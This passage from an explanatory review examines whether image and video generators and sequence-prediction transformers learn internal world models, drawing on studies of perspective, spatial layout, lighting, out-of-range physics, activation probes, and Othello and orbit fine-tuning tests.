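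So one can't treat Sarkar and colleagues' scores as error rates. *ControlVP* (2025) gives more direct evidence of mistakes. It shows generated buildings whose parallel outlines converge at different points, and offers a tool for correcting these errors.

Such errors are strong evidence that a generator doesn't compute its pictures from one exact scene, the way rendering software does, but much weaker evidence that it lacks an approximate description of the scene. People also draw streets with the wrong vanishing points, even though they understand that streets are three-dimensional. Sarkar and colleagues point out that correct perspective requires distant parts of the picture to agree precisely. A rough internal depth map wouldn't provide that agreement.

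### Putting things where the prompt asks

Text-to-image models also put objects in the wrong places. *Beyond the Training Cameras* describes arranging objects in space as a remaining weakness of these models. In Yiflach and colleagues' tests, for example, FLUX.1-dev on its own had low accuracy on relative positions.

A generator could fail this test despite having a good description of the scene, because it must first turn the prompt into a layout. Steering the noisy image roughly tripled FLUX's accuracy, so the model could draw many arrangements that it hadn't produced from the prompt alone. Much of the problem seems to lie in getting from language to layout.

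"A dog to the left of the car" can mean the viewer's left or the car's own left. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) examines this kind of ambiguity. A model can satisfy the first reading by positioning the dog and the car correctly in a flat picture. For the second, it must also account for the direction the car faces, so the second reading is a better test of whether the model represents a three-dimensional scene.

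### Adding a sphere to a real room

One can test whether a generator predicts the effects of a change by asking it to add an object whose correct appearance is known. In *Shedding Light* (2026), Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues did this with lighting. They used photographs of 1,006 indoor scenes, each lit from up to 24 directions, with a real grey sphere in every shot. They covered the sphere with a flat grey disc and asked 16 generators from the past four years to paint a matte sphere in its place. They then estimated the light's direction from the painted sphere's shading and compared it with the direction measured from the real sphere.

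Lighting accuracy did not improve over the four years, although the models grew larger and trained on more data. The models also favoured light from the front, and their errors grew as the true light moved away from that position. A generator that mostly shaded spheres the way they usually look in photographs would make the same kind of error.

But most of the models did track how the light varied across a room. Giroux and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do more than match the colours immediately around the sphere. The tracking is hard to explain with purely local rules, though it doesn't require an accurate model of the lamp.

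The test covers only indoor scenes with one dominant light. Giroux and colleagues also discarded painted spheres that failed their checks for shape and shading, so the results describe only the more successful attempts. Because the photograph supplies the rest of the scene, the test measures how well a generator interprets an existing room. A generator that does this well could still draw inconsistent light when it generates the whole room.

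### Physical laws outside the training range

Video makes predictions easier to check, because the later frames show what the model predicts. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video diffusion models from scratch on videos of simulated balls that rolled, collided or fell. Each model received the first three frames and continued the video. The researchers measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames.

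For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos with ball sizes and speeds within the training range, barely above the 0.010 that the measurement method gives on the simulator's own videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it.

The models seemed to copy the nearest training case. After training on only very slow and very fast balls, a model given a ball of medium speed tended to slow it down or speed it up. In another experiment, all the training videos showed either red balls or blue squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, the model immediately turned it into a blue square. Kang and colleagues saw no exceptions in 1,400 such tests.

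In every training video, each object kept its shape from beginning to end. The model broke this rule and produced a familiar combination of colour and shape instead. This is good evidence that it hadn't learned the permanence of objects as a general rule, even though the training data never ruled out a world in which everything blue is square.

The model did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built more complicated scenes by choosing four of eight kinds of object, then showed people videos of combinations that the model hadn't seen. People judged 67% of these videos physically wrong when the model had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60.

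Defenders of large video models can use this result to argue that a generator could be a useful simulator without having learned a law. If the training data covers the world densely enough, most requests will be new combinations or intermediate values, and Kang and colleagues' models handled intermediate values well when the gaps in training were small. Those models were also small, with at most 456 million parameters, and trained on very artificial scenes. The experiment shows that learning to denoise videos doesn't automatically produce the underlying law, but it leaves open whether larger models trained on real video could learn one.

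### Recognising an impossible video

Esmati and colleagues argue that video diffusion models encode more physics than their videos show. They ran the sampler backwards from real and simulated videos and trained linear probes on the activations. Some of the videos showed impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On average, probes on the smaller version of Wan 2.1 were about 10 percentage points more accurate than probes on V-JEPA 2, which doesn't generate videos.

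They also applied the method to Kang and colleagues' videos of falling balls. Linear readouts from the activations of three large video generators recovered the ball's initial position almost perfectly, and its initial velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the other two. The activations therefore contain the quantities needed to calculate the ball's path.

This doesn't establish that the models encode physics better than their videos show. Esmati and colleagues didn't measure how often the same generators' videos broke physical laws, and relied on earlier studies for that. The failures Kang and colleagues reported came from much smaller models that were trained differently.

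Recognising an impossible event is also easier than predicting a possible one. By the time the probe reads the activations, the object has already vanished in the input video. A network could detect something unusual without being able to predict what should have happened instead. Ghorbani's simple measure of change between frames was often enough to identify the impossible video in a matched pair.

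To look for a causal role, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one transformer block at a time during generation and checked whether the probes' plausibility scores for the resulting video fell. In Wan, noise in the early blocks had the largest effect, with a peak around blocks 3 to 5, while the probes had been most accurate around block 22. But noise in an early block could damage almost anything about a video, so this doesn't show that the plausibility signal guides generation. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational. A stronger test would shift the activations in the probe's "possible" direction and have people judge whether the generated videos improved.

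### Does the description guide new learning?

Scientists use a model of the world to learn new things from few examples, and Vafa and colleagues based a test on this idea. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If a network organises what it learns around the board, then a new fact about one sequence should carry over to the others that lead to the same board.

They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on a small set of labelled games. Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after the moves $x$, and let $\hat{m}(x)$ be the label that the fine-tuned network predicts. Over many random labellings, two quantities matter:

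$$P\big[\hat{m}(x)=\hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-P\big[\hat{m}(x)=\hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

The first score is high if the network treats identical boards alike, and the second is high if it distinguishes different boards. The table gives both scores for a transformer. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is uninformative.

| Transformer | Treats identical boards alike | Keeps different boards apart |
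|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello games first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on games | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Training on games did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at distinguishing different ones. Yet after that training, the move it ranked highest was legal about 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason in the networks' tendency to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, so it had recovered enough of the board for its original training task.

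For an image generator, the equivalent of two boards with the same legal moves would be two scenes that produce the same picture. A house and a film-set façade can look identical from the street, and training on single pictures does little to teach a network to distinguish them. One would then expect the network to represent the surfaces visible from one viewpoint, but not to represent the far side definitely. This fits the finding of good depth maps but poor matching across views. It also fits the Janus problem, in which every view of an object looks right but the object as a whole doesn't.

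Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But after the model was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its predictions followed no sensible law. The researchers searched for a formula that fit them and got a different one for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass.

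This is the best evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the model a scientist would expect, but it may depend heavily on how the network learns. *From Kepler to Newton* describes a transformer that predicts coordinates as continuous numbers and learns to tolerate small errors in its input. When it could use only the recent past, it learned to compute forces, as Newton did. Without that restriction, it fitted the parameters of an ellipse, as Kepler did. An ellipse is a good model of an orbit, so a network that fails a test for Newton's laws may have learned a different model rather than none.

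All these tests used sequence models. For image generators, the nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, and it is mixed. What Marigold learned about depth carried over from synthetic images to photographs, but much less well from streets to interiors. A closer equivalent of the Othello test would use many pictures of the same rooms with different lighting, colours and textures. Researchers would give each arrangement of furniture a random label, fine-tune the generator on a few of the pictures, and check whether the label carried over to the same arrangement in new colours and light. They would need to run the same test on an untrained network and on DINOv2 to see whether learning to generate images adds anything.
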